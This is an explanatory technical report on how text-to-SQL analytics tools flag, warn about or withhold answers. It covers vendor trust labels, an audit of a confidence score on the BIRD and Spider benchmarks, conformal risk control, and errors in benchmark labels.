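Business users may instead see Snowflake CoWork, a chat application that uses Cortex Analyst as one of its tools. Snowflake says data teams can add "Verified Answers", and the application can also classify a question as out of scope. In a post that uses the product's earlier name, Snowflake Intelligence, Snowflake wrote that a green shield marks verified answers.

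### What Databricks' product does when unsure

*Use a Genie space to explore business data*, a guide for business users of Databricks' Genie, explains that if Genie can't answer a question, it may ask for clarification or say that it lacks the information. For example, it might ask what "churned" means when a user wants to know how many customers churned in the past year. The guide lists the source tables, reasoning steps, SQL and filters among the parts of a response, but no confidence number.

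Genie marks some answers as "Trusted", meaning that it used a query or function that somebody on the data team had prepared. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, these answers come from logic that a person has verified. They follow that logic more closely than answers from Cortex Analyst, where the model writes a new query from the verified one. A Trusted answer comes close to meeting Wu's rule, because Genie chooses the approved query and fills in its blanks but doesn't rewrite its logic.

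The main difference from Wu's design is that Genie shows the answer without first asking the user to confirm the matched query. According to the guide, Genie can occasionally match a question to the wrong approved query. Once the answer appears, the user can click "Show more" to inspect the match and change the values in the blanks. Genie also generates its own summary of the results, so a careful user should compare it with the result table.

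Genie can also recheck its SQL with a feature called Inspect, which was still in public preview in November 2026. Inspect writes smaller queries to test details such as filters, date ranges and joins. If it finds a problem, it writes a new query, compares it with the original and returns the one it judges more accurate. Databricks doesn't describe any score or refusal at the end of this check, so the user may receive a better query but gets no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

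Another label applies to a whole Genie agent, a chat interface with its own tables and instructions. Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* explains that authorised staff can mark an agent as "certified" or "deprecated". A certified agent can still write new, unchecked queries, so the label doesn't mean that anyone has checked an individual answer.

### What a trust label tells the user

The vendors' documents describe these responses:

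| | Snowflake Cortex Analyst | Databricks Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | When an administrator has blocked the topic | When it lacks the information to answer |
| Asks the user | Suggests clearer questions, or asks for details that an administrator requires | Asks a clarifying question |
| Identifies approved queries | Names the verified query that guided the SQL | Marks the answer "Trusted" |
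| Documented confidence number | None | None |

Smaller vendors use similar labels. In *Verified answers*, the analytics company Lightdash describes an agent that can reuse an answer the customer's team has checked. Saved charts based on such answers carry a "verified" badge.

These trust labels show where a query came from, whereas the score in the product that Venkat and Anjali audited determines whether the user sees an answer, an answer with a warning or no answer. The labels don't give the probability that the query answers the user's particular question, and they are least helpful for new questions, which usually get no label. An unlabelled answer might be almost certainly right or little better than a guess.

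A company could make the label more informative by checking a sample of past answers. If 98% of the labelled answers and 80% of the unlabelled ones were correct, the label would work as a rough confidence number with two values. The company could then apply Chow's rule. At a penalty of 9, for example, it would show only the labelled answers and send the other questions to an analyst.

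## A commercial score that shows, flags or withholds each answer

Unlike Snowflake and Databricks, the analytics company Numberz.ai gives every answer a numerical Interpretive Evidence Score. Answers that score at least 0.80 appear normally, and those between 0.60 and 0.80 appear with a warning. The system withholds anything lower and gives the reason.

The designers chose the score's weights and thresholds by judgement and had not measured how well they worked. The company's founders, Venkat and Anjali, published that measurement in October 2026, and many of the results count against their own design. They tested a version of the score that they rebuilt from the design document, and the product's code differs from it in places.

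### How the score is built

The answering system is an agent that looks up tables, runs queries and writes a short report. It does this five times for each question. The user sees the first report, and the system uses the other four only to measure agreement.

The score starts as a weighted average of five terms:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GROUNDED | 0.30 | Whether the tables exist, the joined columns share most of their keys, and the returned values are real data |
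| SCHEMA | 0.20 | Whether numbers in the report appear in the query results |
| SAFETY | 0.20 | The lower of a checklist score and an agreement score |
| RETRIEVE | 0.20 | Evidence from outside the database, which the tests did not use |
| COMPLETE | 0.10 | The share of the question's parts that the report covers |

If the system can't measure a term, it leaves the term out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights.

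The checklist score in SAFETY is 1 if the checks find nothing wrong. It drops to 0.5 if a judge model, GPT-5 mini, reports a lesser problem, and to 0 if the judge reports an unsupported claim. For the agreement score, the system groups the five samples by query result and computes

agreement = 1 − H/ln 5, where H = −Σ p × ln p

and p is the share of samples in each group. Agreement is 1 if all five results match, 0.69 if four match and one differs, and 0 if all five differ.

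The designers considered some faults too serious for good results on other measures to offset. A hard cap limits the score to 0.59 if a query names a table that doesn't exist, joins columns whose keys barely overlap, or returns a code for missing data, such as −1, as a real value. The same cap applies if the report contains a number that no query returned or a claim that the data doesn't support. A softer cap of 0.79 applies when the system could measure too few terms.

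### A remark that hides a correct answer

Suppose a user asks how many superheroes have the power Super Strength, and all five samples return the same correct count. The report includes the count and the remark "Super Strength appears frequently in the dataset". The judge reports the remark as an unsupported claim, because one count can't show that a power is frequent. Venkat and Anjali quote the remark from the test on BIRD, but the rest of this example is invented.

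The table compares this answer with a second invented answer, which covers only half of what the user asked. The judge counts the omission as a fault, but no hard cap applies.

| | Correct count with an unsupported remark | Half of the question answered |
|---|---|---|
| GROUNDED | 1 | 1 |
| SCHEMA | 1 | 1 |
| SAFETY | 0 | 0.5 |
| COMPLETE | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| After the hard cap | 0.59 | 0.81 |
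| What the user sees | A refusal | The answer, without a warning |

The first average is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The five samples agree completely, but SAFETY takes the lower of its two scores, so the agreement does not raise the score. That score alone would lead to a warning, but the hard cap turns it into a refusal. Without the remark, the answer would have scored 1.00.

In the tests, the researchers removed half the rows or a requested column from 60 correct answers. A quarter of the altered answers still appeared without a warning.

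### Results on BIRD

GPT-5.1 answered BIRD's 1,534 development questions using a trimmed version of the product's instructions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers against the reference queries, because exact matching rejects a correct answer if it gives a name instead of an ID. Of the 1,515 answers it could grade, 72.9% were correct.

The score ranked these answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.624. The gate withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers (about 179) but also 35.7% of the correct ones (about 394). By the reliability score, using the gate is better than showing every answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.2.

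The score also did not work as a probability:

| Score | Share correct | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 84.4% | The answer |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 62.5% | The answer |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.5% | The answer with a warning |
| Exactly 0.59 | 70.4% | A refusal |

The hard cap had limited 534 answers to a score of exactly 0.59. These answers were right almost twice as often as those scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, which users would have seen. The confidence score had a Brier score of 0.209, slightly worse than the 0.198 from giving every answer the average accuracy of 0.729 as its score.

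Venkat and Anjali then rebuilt the score one step at a time to find where it went wrong. The last column shows the same calculation for Spider, which they tested later:

| Step | AUROC, BIRD | AUROC, Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score alone | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| Lower of agreement and checklist | 0.620 | 0.565 |
| Weighted average of all terms | 0.638 | 0.584 |
| With caps | 0.624 | 0.566 |

Almost all the useful information came from agreement, and the checklist removed much of it. The cap for unsupported claims applied to 30% of the BIRD answers, and 71.9% of those were right, about the same as the average. Most of the unsupported claims were side remarks like the one about Super Strength. The model made them because the product's instructions told it to add comparisons and interpretation to every answer.

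The other checks worked as intended, but the errors they detect rarely occurred. When the researchers altered correct answers to include missing tables, bad joins, codes presented as values or wrong numbers, the system withheld all 240 of them. It withheld fewer than half of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 actually wrote, so a company that tested its product only with planted errors would greatly overestimate how many real ones it catches.

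### One number for several kinds of fault

Venkat and Anjali suggest that part of the problem was "asking one scalar to carry several kinds of assurance". Unsupported remarks appeared in the commentary of 23.8% of the BIRD answers. They are a fault, since a manager might repeat one in a meeting, but they are weak evidence of whether the figure is right, so they shouldn't lower a number that users read as confidence in the figure.

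The faults also call for different responses. The system could delete an unsupported remark and keep the answer. If it answers only half of the question, it should tell the user which half is missing. If the samples disagree about the figure, a warning or a refusal makes sense. A score of 0.75 could result from any of these faults, so the user can't work out what to do from the number alone.

The case for a single number is that the system has to make one decision about each answer, and few users would study five separate scores. That number can estimate correctness alone, with other faults reported in words beside the answer. *GROUND* (2026) describes an analytics system with approved metric definitions that responds differently to different kinds of problem. The system asks for clarification when a user mentions "growth" without naming a metric, rejects a metric that has no approved definition,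 and flags a query that would use a lot of computing power because it has no time limit.

### A rule led by agreement

After the BIRD results, the researchers wrote a simpler rule. The score is now the share of the five samples, including the answer shown, whose results match that answer. The system shows the answer normally if at least four samples agree, adds a warning if three agree, and refuses if two or fewer agree.

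The new measure also takes into account which answer the user sees. If four samples agree and one differs, the old agreement score is 0.69 whichever answer is shown. The new score is 0.8 if the answer shown is among the four and 0.2 if it is the odd one. In practice, the answer shown was rarely the odd one, and the change improved AUROC by less than 0.02.

Some checks remain, but they can only lower the score. A missing table, a bad join or a code presented as a value still limits it to 0.59. The limit is 0.79 if a number is unmatched, the evidence is thin, the answer itself has a problem, or the answer covers less than half of the question. Remarks in the commentary no longer affect the score. The Super Strength answer would score 1.00, and the half-answered question would get a warning.

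Before generating any answers for Spider, the researchers fixed the rule and wrote down four hypotheses. They then graded 983 answers, of which 910 were right and 73 wrong:

| Rule | AUROC | Shown normally | Shown with a warning | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.566 | 459 right, 30 wrong | 5 right, 3 wrong | 446 right, 40 wrong |
| Agreement with checks | 0.725 | 692 right, 31 wrong | 138 right, 16 wrong | 80 right, 26 wrong |
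| Agreement alone | 0.749 | 849 right, 40 wrong | 27 right, 7 wrong | 34 right, 26 wrong |

The main hypothesis held. AUROC rose by 0.159, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.097 to 0.221. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%, as the second hypothesis had predicted. Accuracy also rose, from 93.9% to 95.7%, among answers shown normally.

Part of that improvement came from withholding fewer answers overall, since the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%. The researchers estimate that if the original score had withheld 35.6% of wrong answers, it would have withheld about 31% of correct ones, so most of the improvement came from better separating right answers from wrong ones. The original withheld 14 more wrong answers than the new rule, but also 366 more right ones. It would be the better choice only for a company that considers showing a wrong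 answer at least 26 times as bad as withholding a right one.

The three-way gate's warnings were of limited use. The original score produced a warning for only 8 of the 983 answers, so it worked almost like a plain refusal. The new rule produced warnings for 154 answers, but 90% of those were right, compared with 96% of the answers it showed without a warning.

Many of these warnings came from the checks. Compared with using agreement alone, adding the checks removed 157 right and 9 wrong answers from the group shown normally. It also withheld 46 more right answers and no more wrong ones. In a repeat of the BIRD test, the checks raised accuracy among answers shown normally by 2.4 percentage points. Venkat and Anjali point out that the checks were meant for messier records, where bad joins and missing-data codes are common, and that the benchmarks can't measure how well they work there.

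How often a withheld answer is right also depends on the data. Of the answers the new rule withheld, 75% were right on Spider and 54% in the repeat on BIRD. By Chow's rule, refusing the Spider group makes sense only if the penalty is above 3, while a penalty of 1.2 is enough for the BIRD group. A company should therefore set the thresholds using its own labelled answers.

### The failed hypothesis and other limits

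On BIRD, answers whose final query returned no rows were right only 6.5% of the time, and 3.2% in the repeat. The researchers' third hypothesis was that such answers on Spider would be at least 30 percentage points less accurate than average. It failed, because they were right 73.0% of the time, only 19.6 points below average. One possible reason is that an empty result is sometimes the correct answer in Spider's small databases.

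The fourth hypothesis was that agreement combined with checks would rank answers at least as well as agreement alone. Agreement alone ranked them better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The test also departed from its plan. The researchers lost the software that had run the first BIRD test and had to rebuild it, along with the instructions for the answering, judging and grading models. The scoring rule, its thresholds and the policy for excluding answers did not change. Spider produced 73 wrong answers, below the researchers' minimum of 100. The researchers also kept the plan in a private repository until 29 October 2026, so its date has not been independently confirmed.

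The main hypothesis was undemanding, since the BIRD analysis had already shown how the original score lost its information. The Spider test was mostly a check on whether the same loss would happen again.

The grades are also uncertain. When the rebuilt grading model regraded the first set of BIRD answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. Two people checked ten Spider answers and agreed with the model on all of them, but ten is too few to estimate its error rate. However, the main result does not depend on the grading model, since AUROC on Spider still rose from 0.551 to 0.669 with exact matching of results.

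Measuring agreement across five samples also uses about five times as many tokens as generating one. In the repeat on BIRD, a question took an average of 23 model calls and 171,000 input tokens. Even with the five samples running in parallel, the median wait was 17.8 seconds, though this was on a slower, cheaper service tier.

A company could reduce the cost by stopping early when the first four samples match, since the fifth can't bring agreement below 0.80. Anavi and colleagues trained small models to predict when further runs would no longer change an estimate of consistency, and needed 35% fewer calls than a standard statistical rule. But their method requires a verdict on every run, and they designed it for dozens of runs rather than five.

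### Judges and a second model family

These results look more favourable to agreement than those of *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson's comparison of signals, in which LLM judges clearly beat it. After a reviewer asked for a similar test, Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 estimate the probability that each of its own answers was right. The table shows AUROC, using Richardson's agreement of query text and his GPT-4o judge:

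| Signal | Richardson, BIRD | Richardson, Spider | Audit, first BIRD run | Audit, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.675 | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.749 |
| Judge | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.715 | 0.805 |
| Both combined | 0.754 | | 0.771 | 0.837 |

Much of the gap between the audit's and Richardson's figures for agreement comes from different grading. Richardson counted an answer as correct only if its result matched the reference. Under that rule, agreement in the audit had an AUROC of 0.692 on BIRD and 0.651 on Spider, close to his figures.

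It doesn't explain why the judge did worse in the audit. With exact matching, the judge ranked below agreement on both benchmarks. One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 was judging its own answers, so it could repeat the misreading that caused the error. Richardson's two best judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were stronger than the model that wrote the queries, and Claude came from another provider. But GPT-4o-mini also beat agreement when it judged its own queries, so this can't be the whole explanation. Exact matching also marks many answers wrong for their form, and a judge that looks only for real errors can't be expected to predict those.

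When the model graded the answers, averaging the judge's estimate with agreement improved the ranking in every test. That result needs caution because the writer, judge and grader models all came from OpenAI and may share tendencies. The judge's probabilities were also poorly calibrated. On Spider, their Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.069 from assigning every answer the average accuracy.

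Both studies found that a model from another provider helps identify wrong answers. Venkat and Anjali asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 each Spider question once. Its result differed from GPT-5.1's for 28% of the answers, and 81.0% of those were right, compared with 92.6% overall. Using Claude's answer to break ties between answers with the same level of agreement raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. The gain was smaller with exact matching. The evidence for adding a second model family is stronger than the evidence for adding a judge from the same family, but a second family requires running another agent for every question.

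A version that needs less computation might be possible. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read an existing answer once and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. They used small open models and did not test SQL.

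Models from different families can also share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance alone would produce about 5 matches. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's own samples matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

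### When every sample shares the wrong definition

Agreement shows whether a model interprets a question the same way each time, but it doesn't reveal when that interpretation differs from what the organisation means. Venkat and Anjali describe such a case from a trial of their system on a government organisation's records of hazardous materials.

A user asked how many pounds of water the organisation used per year. One set of tables had columns for chemical registry numbers and pounds, so the model added up the rows for water. It reported 329,949 pounds for 2024 and made the same choice on repeated runs. But the tables were meant for reporting what the organisation stored, and they recorded the full weight of any product containing water. Storing 100 pounds of a cleaner that was 5% water would add 100 pounds to the total, even if nobody had used any of it.

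An expert at the organisation then explained that "used" there meant the weight of the water itself in products issued to staff. To compute it, the query had to start from the records of issued products and look up each product's water percentage in its safety data sheet. With this definition, the system returned 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods, and nobody has checked the second one independently, so the difference between them doesn't measure the size of the error.

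None of the deterministic checks would have caught the first answer. The tables existed, the query had no joins, and every number in the report came from its result. If all samples chose the same tables, agreement would be 1.00. The count of sites is the same kind of error.

A model's samples often share the same reading even for simpler choices. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) wrote questions that allow two reasonable calculations, such as counting rows or counting distinct items. They drew five samples from each model for each of 55 questions, and no model produced both calculations for more than 14 of them.

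A second model family doesn't always help here either. On 17 BIRD questions, two Claude models and two GPT models all chose the same reading, while the reference query used another. For "How many of the banned cards are white border?", the reference query counts 258 rows, while the models' reading counts 89 distinct cards. Both readings are defensible, but a user who wanted the row count would get the number of distinct cards, with all four models in agreement.

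A system can look directly for ambiguity in a question's wording. Xu and colleagues had a model list the possible readings and then answer each one separately. On their own questions, this raised the share of ambiguous questions for which both readings were returned by 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer, with no loss of precision on clear questions. They did not test cases like the water one, where a definition is missing from both the question and the database.

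Mistakes about business rules may also be more common in companies than on BIRD. *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require company knowledge, analysed 982 failed queries by Qwen 3.6 Max. The main error was a wrong filter in 54.6% of them and the wrong data scope, such as the reporting period or business unit, in another 14.4%. A query with either error can use real tables, pass every join check and return numbers that the report quotes correctly.

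### Using approved definitions as checks

Venkat and Anjali propose turning experts' definitions into checks on the query. For example, a rule could require answers about usage to come from the records of issued products. If the query reads the storage tables instead, the system would withhold the answer and name the rule.

*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on financial metrics. Suppose a company used to subtract refunds from the month they were paid, but now subtracts them from the month of the original sale. A query that follows the old rule still gives the right January figure if nobody has yet returned a January purchase. The method runs the query on small invented sets of sales and refunds for which the two rules give different totals.

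Of 144 cases in which a query broke the approved definition, 63 still gave the right figure on the current data. Running each query on eight invented data sets exposed 137 of the 144. The method rejected none of the 36 queries that agreed with the definition on every test. These are good results, but the researchers wrote the database structure and the definitions themselves. A company would have to define each of its metrics as precisely, and the system would still have to identify which metric a user means by "used".

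It is not yet clear how much such definitions would improve warnings, because they can also improve the answers. In the water case, the expert's definition changed the query, but that doesn't show that a checker would have caught the original error. Venkat and Anjali plan to separate the two effects by giving the definitions to the answering system, the checker, both or neither. When only the checker has them, the answers will be the same as when neither does, so the checks must account for any additional errors caught. They also plan to count the correct answers that the new checks withhold.

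## Guaranteed error rates and the labels they depend on

A company that tunes a threshold on past questions knows how often the system erred on those questions, but it wants a guarantee about future ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to make one. The method extends conformal prediction, which Chen and colleagues used in RTS to guarantee only the choice of tables and columns. Conformal risk control can cover the final answer by limiting the expected share of all questions that the system answers wrongly.

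### Choosing the threshold

The company starts with n past questions and a label for each, showing whether the system's query was right. A wrong answer counts as 1, and a right answer or a refusal counts as 0. Let W(t) be the number of labelled questions that the system would answer wrongly with a confidence threshold of t. For a limit α, the system uses the lowest threshold at which

(W(t) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

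If no threshold meets the condition, the system refuses everything.

Take the invented system from the section on metrics, with its 100 labelled queries and a limit of 10%:

| Groups answered | Wrong answers | (W + 1) ÷ 101 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 2 | 3.0% | Yes |
| High and middle | 12 | 12.9% | No |
| All three | 26 | 26.7% | No |

The system therefore answers only the high group and refuses 60% of questions.

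The added 1 makes this a guarantee about a new question. Suppose the company knew the labels of all 101 questions, including the new one, and chose the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 10% of them wrongly. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 101, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 10%. The company doesn't know the new question's label, so it assumes the worst and counts the question as a wrong answer. This can only make the threshold higher, and a higher threshold never adds a wrong answer.

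The added 1 also sets a minimum sample size. A 10% limit needs at least 9 labelled questions and a 1% limit needs at least 99, even if the system makes no mistakes on them.

### A limit on all questions, not on the answers shown

This method controls marginal risk, which counts refused questions in the total, and not selective risk, which matters more to a user who has just received a figure. The two are linked:

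marginal risk = coverage × selective risk

If the company in the example raises its limit to 13%, the system can also answer the questions in the middle group. It then answers 12 of the 100 questions wrongly, which is within the limit. But it shows only 80 answers, so 15% of them are wrong. At the extreme, a system could answer one question in ten, get every answer wrong and still meet a 10% limit. A vendor that advertises a guaranteed error rate should state whether it means the share of all questions or the share of answers shown.

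Guaranteeing selective risk takes more data, because only the answered questions provide evidence about it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests several ways to do it. The simplest requires

observed selective risk + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m) ≤ α,

where m is the number of labelled questions that the system answers and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For the high group, m is 40 and the observed risk is 5%. With δ at 10%, the left side is 24%, so the company could not promise 10%. It would need about 600 answered questions with the same error rate, or 1,500 labelled questions at 40% coverage. Tighter formulas need fewer.

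The larger sample also allows a stronger guarantee. Kotte's guarantee holds for at least 90% of the samples a company might draw. The guarantee on marginal risk holds only on average over samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too loose.

### When schemas or users change

The proof requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If someone shuffled all 101 questions, nothing about them should reveal which one was new. A question fails this test if it is about a table the company added last week or comes from a department that has just started using the product. Changing the model also breaks the guarantee, because the labels describe the old model's queries.

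A change in the mix of questions is easier to handle. Suppose finance staff asked 10% of the labelled questions but will ask 50% of future ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the company weights each labelled question by how much more or less common its type will be. Each labelled finance question would then count five times, and every other question about 0.56 times. This works only if queries for each type of question are as likely to be right as before. It can't help with a new schema, because there are no old questions about it to weight.

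Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, using tasks such as extracting names and answering trivia questions. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't reduce that number. Kotte also proves that if a company learns whether an answer was correct only when it shows that answer, no method that ever answers can guarantee a limit on selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) under every possible change in the data. The company therefore has to check some refused questions as well.

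### The minimum refusal rate

Some limits force a system to refuse many questions, however good its confidence score is. Let μ be the share of wrong answers if the system answered everything, and r the share it refuses. At best, every refused question is one that it would have got wrong. It then still gives wrong answers to μ − r of all questions and shows answers to 1 − r. To keep selective risk within α,

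(μ − r) ÷ (1 − r) ≤ α, and therefore r ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α).

Kotte proves this bound and shows that a perfect ranking attains it. With a base error of 26% and a limit of 10%, the system must refuse at least 0.16/0.90, or 17.8%, of questions. If the limit applies to marginal risk, the same reasoning gives a minimum of μ − α, or 16%.

The example system also has a base error of 26%, but it has to refuse 60% of questions to meet either limit. The difference comes from its confidence numbers, which don't separate correct queries from incorrect ones within a group. A better signal could avoid many of those refusals, but only a more accurate model could lower the minimum refusal rate.

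Kotte recommends computing the minimum refusal rate before any other work on a guarantee. The best agents on the BEAVER warehouse benchmark are right 10.8% of the time, so they would have to refuse at least 88% of questions to keep selective risk at 10%. A company with such results should improve the system before working on a guarantee.

### One database or many

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (September 2026), Liu and colleagues examined the labels, which have so far been taken as given. They used the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider that covers 19 databases. Four models specialised in SQL each wrote 50 queries per question, and the researchers repeated this three times. The system answered with a query from the largest group that returned matching results and used agreement as its confidence. The researchers then split the questions in half 200 times,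 each time setting a confidence threshold on one half with a marginal risk limit of 10% and measuring the risk on the other.

They judged correctness in two ways. The ordinary way compares a query's result with the reference query's result on the one database that comes with the benchmark. The stricter way also runs both queries on 24 to 59 test databases with the same tables but different rows, and requires the results to match on every one.

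The ordinary check, which compares query results on one database, can accept a wrong query because different queries can return the same result by chance. To measure how often this happens, the researchers made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition. Of the 832 changed queries whose results differed from the reference query's on at least one test database, 7% still matched on the ordinary one.

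The table shows marginal risk with a limit of 10%:

| Model | Ordinary labels | Stricter labels | Stricter labels, after resetting the system | Change in coverage after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% | −17 points |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | 9.8% | −14 points |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 9.4% | −14 points |
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% | −5 points |

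A company that used the ordinary labels both to set and to check the threshold would think it had met the limit. Under the stricter labels, the same answers had about twice the permitted risk for three of the four models. The researchers also split the questions by database so that no schema appeared in both halves, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. Across both kinds of split, the stricter labels raised measured risk by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points.

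Resetting the system meant using all the test databases both to group and to label the queries. This brought the risk back to about 10%, almost entirely because the system refused more questions. It chose the same query as before in 97% of cases.

The researchers tried five other confidence scores, including two based on token probabilities, and the risk rose by a similar amount with each.

### Why the stricter labels also err

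If the stricter labels were correct, the remedy would be to use more test databases. Liu and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.6 Sol review 521 answers that matched on the ordinary database but failed on a test database. It attributed them to these causes:

| Cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The question had more than one reasonable reading | 37% |
| The query was wrong | 26% |
| The reference query was probably wrong | 21% |
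| The test database contained unrealistic data | 16% |

A typical ambiguous question asks for the item with the lowest value when two items tie. One query returns both items and another returns only one, and either could be right. One example of unrealistic data was a country name with several country codes.

Some faulty reference queries return wrong results even on the ordinary database. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, while the model's query returns the number. Another question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën. The model's query converts the values to numbers and returns a Mazda.

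Two database engineers then checked 153 reference queries without seeing any model's answers or the AI's verdicts. They found defects in 55% of those the AI had flagged, 20% of those it had examined but not flagged, and 7.5% of those it had never examined. The AI had examined a query only if at least one model's answer to the question had failed the stricter test, which left 305 of the 508 unexamined. Weighting the three groups by size, the researchers estimate that about 17.5% of all the reference queries are defective.

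Two other SQL experts judged all 1,028 distinct answers that two of the models gave in one of the three runs. They saw the question, the schema and the model's query, but no reference query or confidence score, and they had to run each query. They agreed in 98% of cases on whether the answer was right.

The experts rejected 36% to 37% of the answers that had failed the stricter test, depending on the model, and 15% to 18% of those that had passed. The stricter labels therefore mark many good answers as wrong, and they mark bad ones as correct when the model repeats a mistake in the reference query.

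The experts' verdicts give a third measurement of marginal risk for the systems with a 10% limit:

| Model | Ordinary labels | Stricter labels | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The ordinary labels understated the risk for both models. The stricter labels understated it for one model and overstated it for the other, so they don't give a safe upper estimate.

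XiYanSQL's result shows how this can happen even when the statistics are sound. By the ordinary labels, the model got about 10% of questions wrong, so it could meet the 10% limit on marginal risk while refusing about 3% of them. Where the two experts agreed on a verdict, they called 20% of its answers wrong. At that error rate, the model would have to refuse at least 10% of questions to meet the limit, even with a perfect ranking.

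The expert figures cover two models and one benchmark, and they depend on how the researchers counted questions the experts considered ambiguous. Across the nine ways of counting the researchers tried, the experts' risk figure was 6 to 12 percentage points higher than the ordinary one.

### Agreement looks better under its own labels

The choice of database also affects tests of agreement, because queries are both grouped and labeled correct or incorrect by their results on that database. If every customer ordered exactly once, for instance, a query that wrongly counts orders instead of customers returns the same number as the right query and falls into the same group. This raises agreement and also gets the wrong query labeled correct, so agreement looks like a better predictor of correctness than it is.

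Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring agreement on the ordinary database and again on all the test databases. They then computed AUROC under each set of labels:

| Model | Where agreement was measured | AUROC, ordinary labels | AUROC, stricter labels | AUROC, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | Ordinary database | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | All test databases | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
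| XiYanSQL-32B | Ordinary database | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| XiYanSQL-32B | All test databases | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Each version of agreement had a higher AUROC under the labels from its own databases than under the other labels. The same happened in all 16 combinations of four agreement measures and four models. It did not happen with token probabilities, which don't depend on query results.

The experts' labels have no such link to either version. Judged by those labels, using all the test databases clearly improved agreement for Kwai-AutoSQL but not for XiYanSQL. It is more worrying that agreement ranked XiYanSQL's answers only slightly better than chance. The expert column covers one run and only the questions on which both experts agreed, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, AUROC figures for agreement are probably too favourable when they are based on a single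 database.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Spider-Realistic is not unusually bad. BIRD's error rate of 52.8%, mentioned earlier, comes from 498 questions that Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked for *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they checked the 121 questions with public reference queries and found errors in 76, or 62.8%. (The same group has reported 66.1% elsewhere.)

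In both benchmarks, more than half of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. In a database of schools, for instance, the annotators marked the column that distinguishes schools from school districts as not useful, so their queries about schools omitted a necessary filter. Other errors came from a lack of subject knowledge. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten.

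About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples were ambiguous. A benchmark with one reference answer gives a system no credit for asking what the user meant, so it penalises systems that correctly defer on these questions.

Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to joint first, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Some systems moved nine places in the ranking. Part of the change came from clearer questions and hints, not from correcting answers that the benchmark had graded wrongly.

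These errors could distort a confidence number in either direction. If a developer fitted CHESS's confidence to the original labels, the numbers would average about 0.62, which is too low if the corrected accuracy of 81% is right. For SFT CodeS-15B, the numbers would be slightly too high. If CHESS instead refused doubtful queries based on the same labels, it would withhold many good answers. Twelve of the 16 systems did better after the corrections, so BIRD's original labels seem more likely to make a system too cautious than too confident. On Spider-Realistic, however, the ordinary labels made the system too confident.

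An earlier theoretical paper, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2022), found that noisy labels usually make conformal guarantees more cautious, with a few exceptions. For example, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and 10% of the labels flip at random, it appears to be wrong 18% of the time, because far more right answers than wrong ones get a false label. The company then sets a stricter threshold than it needs.

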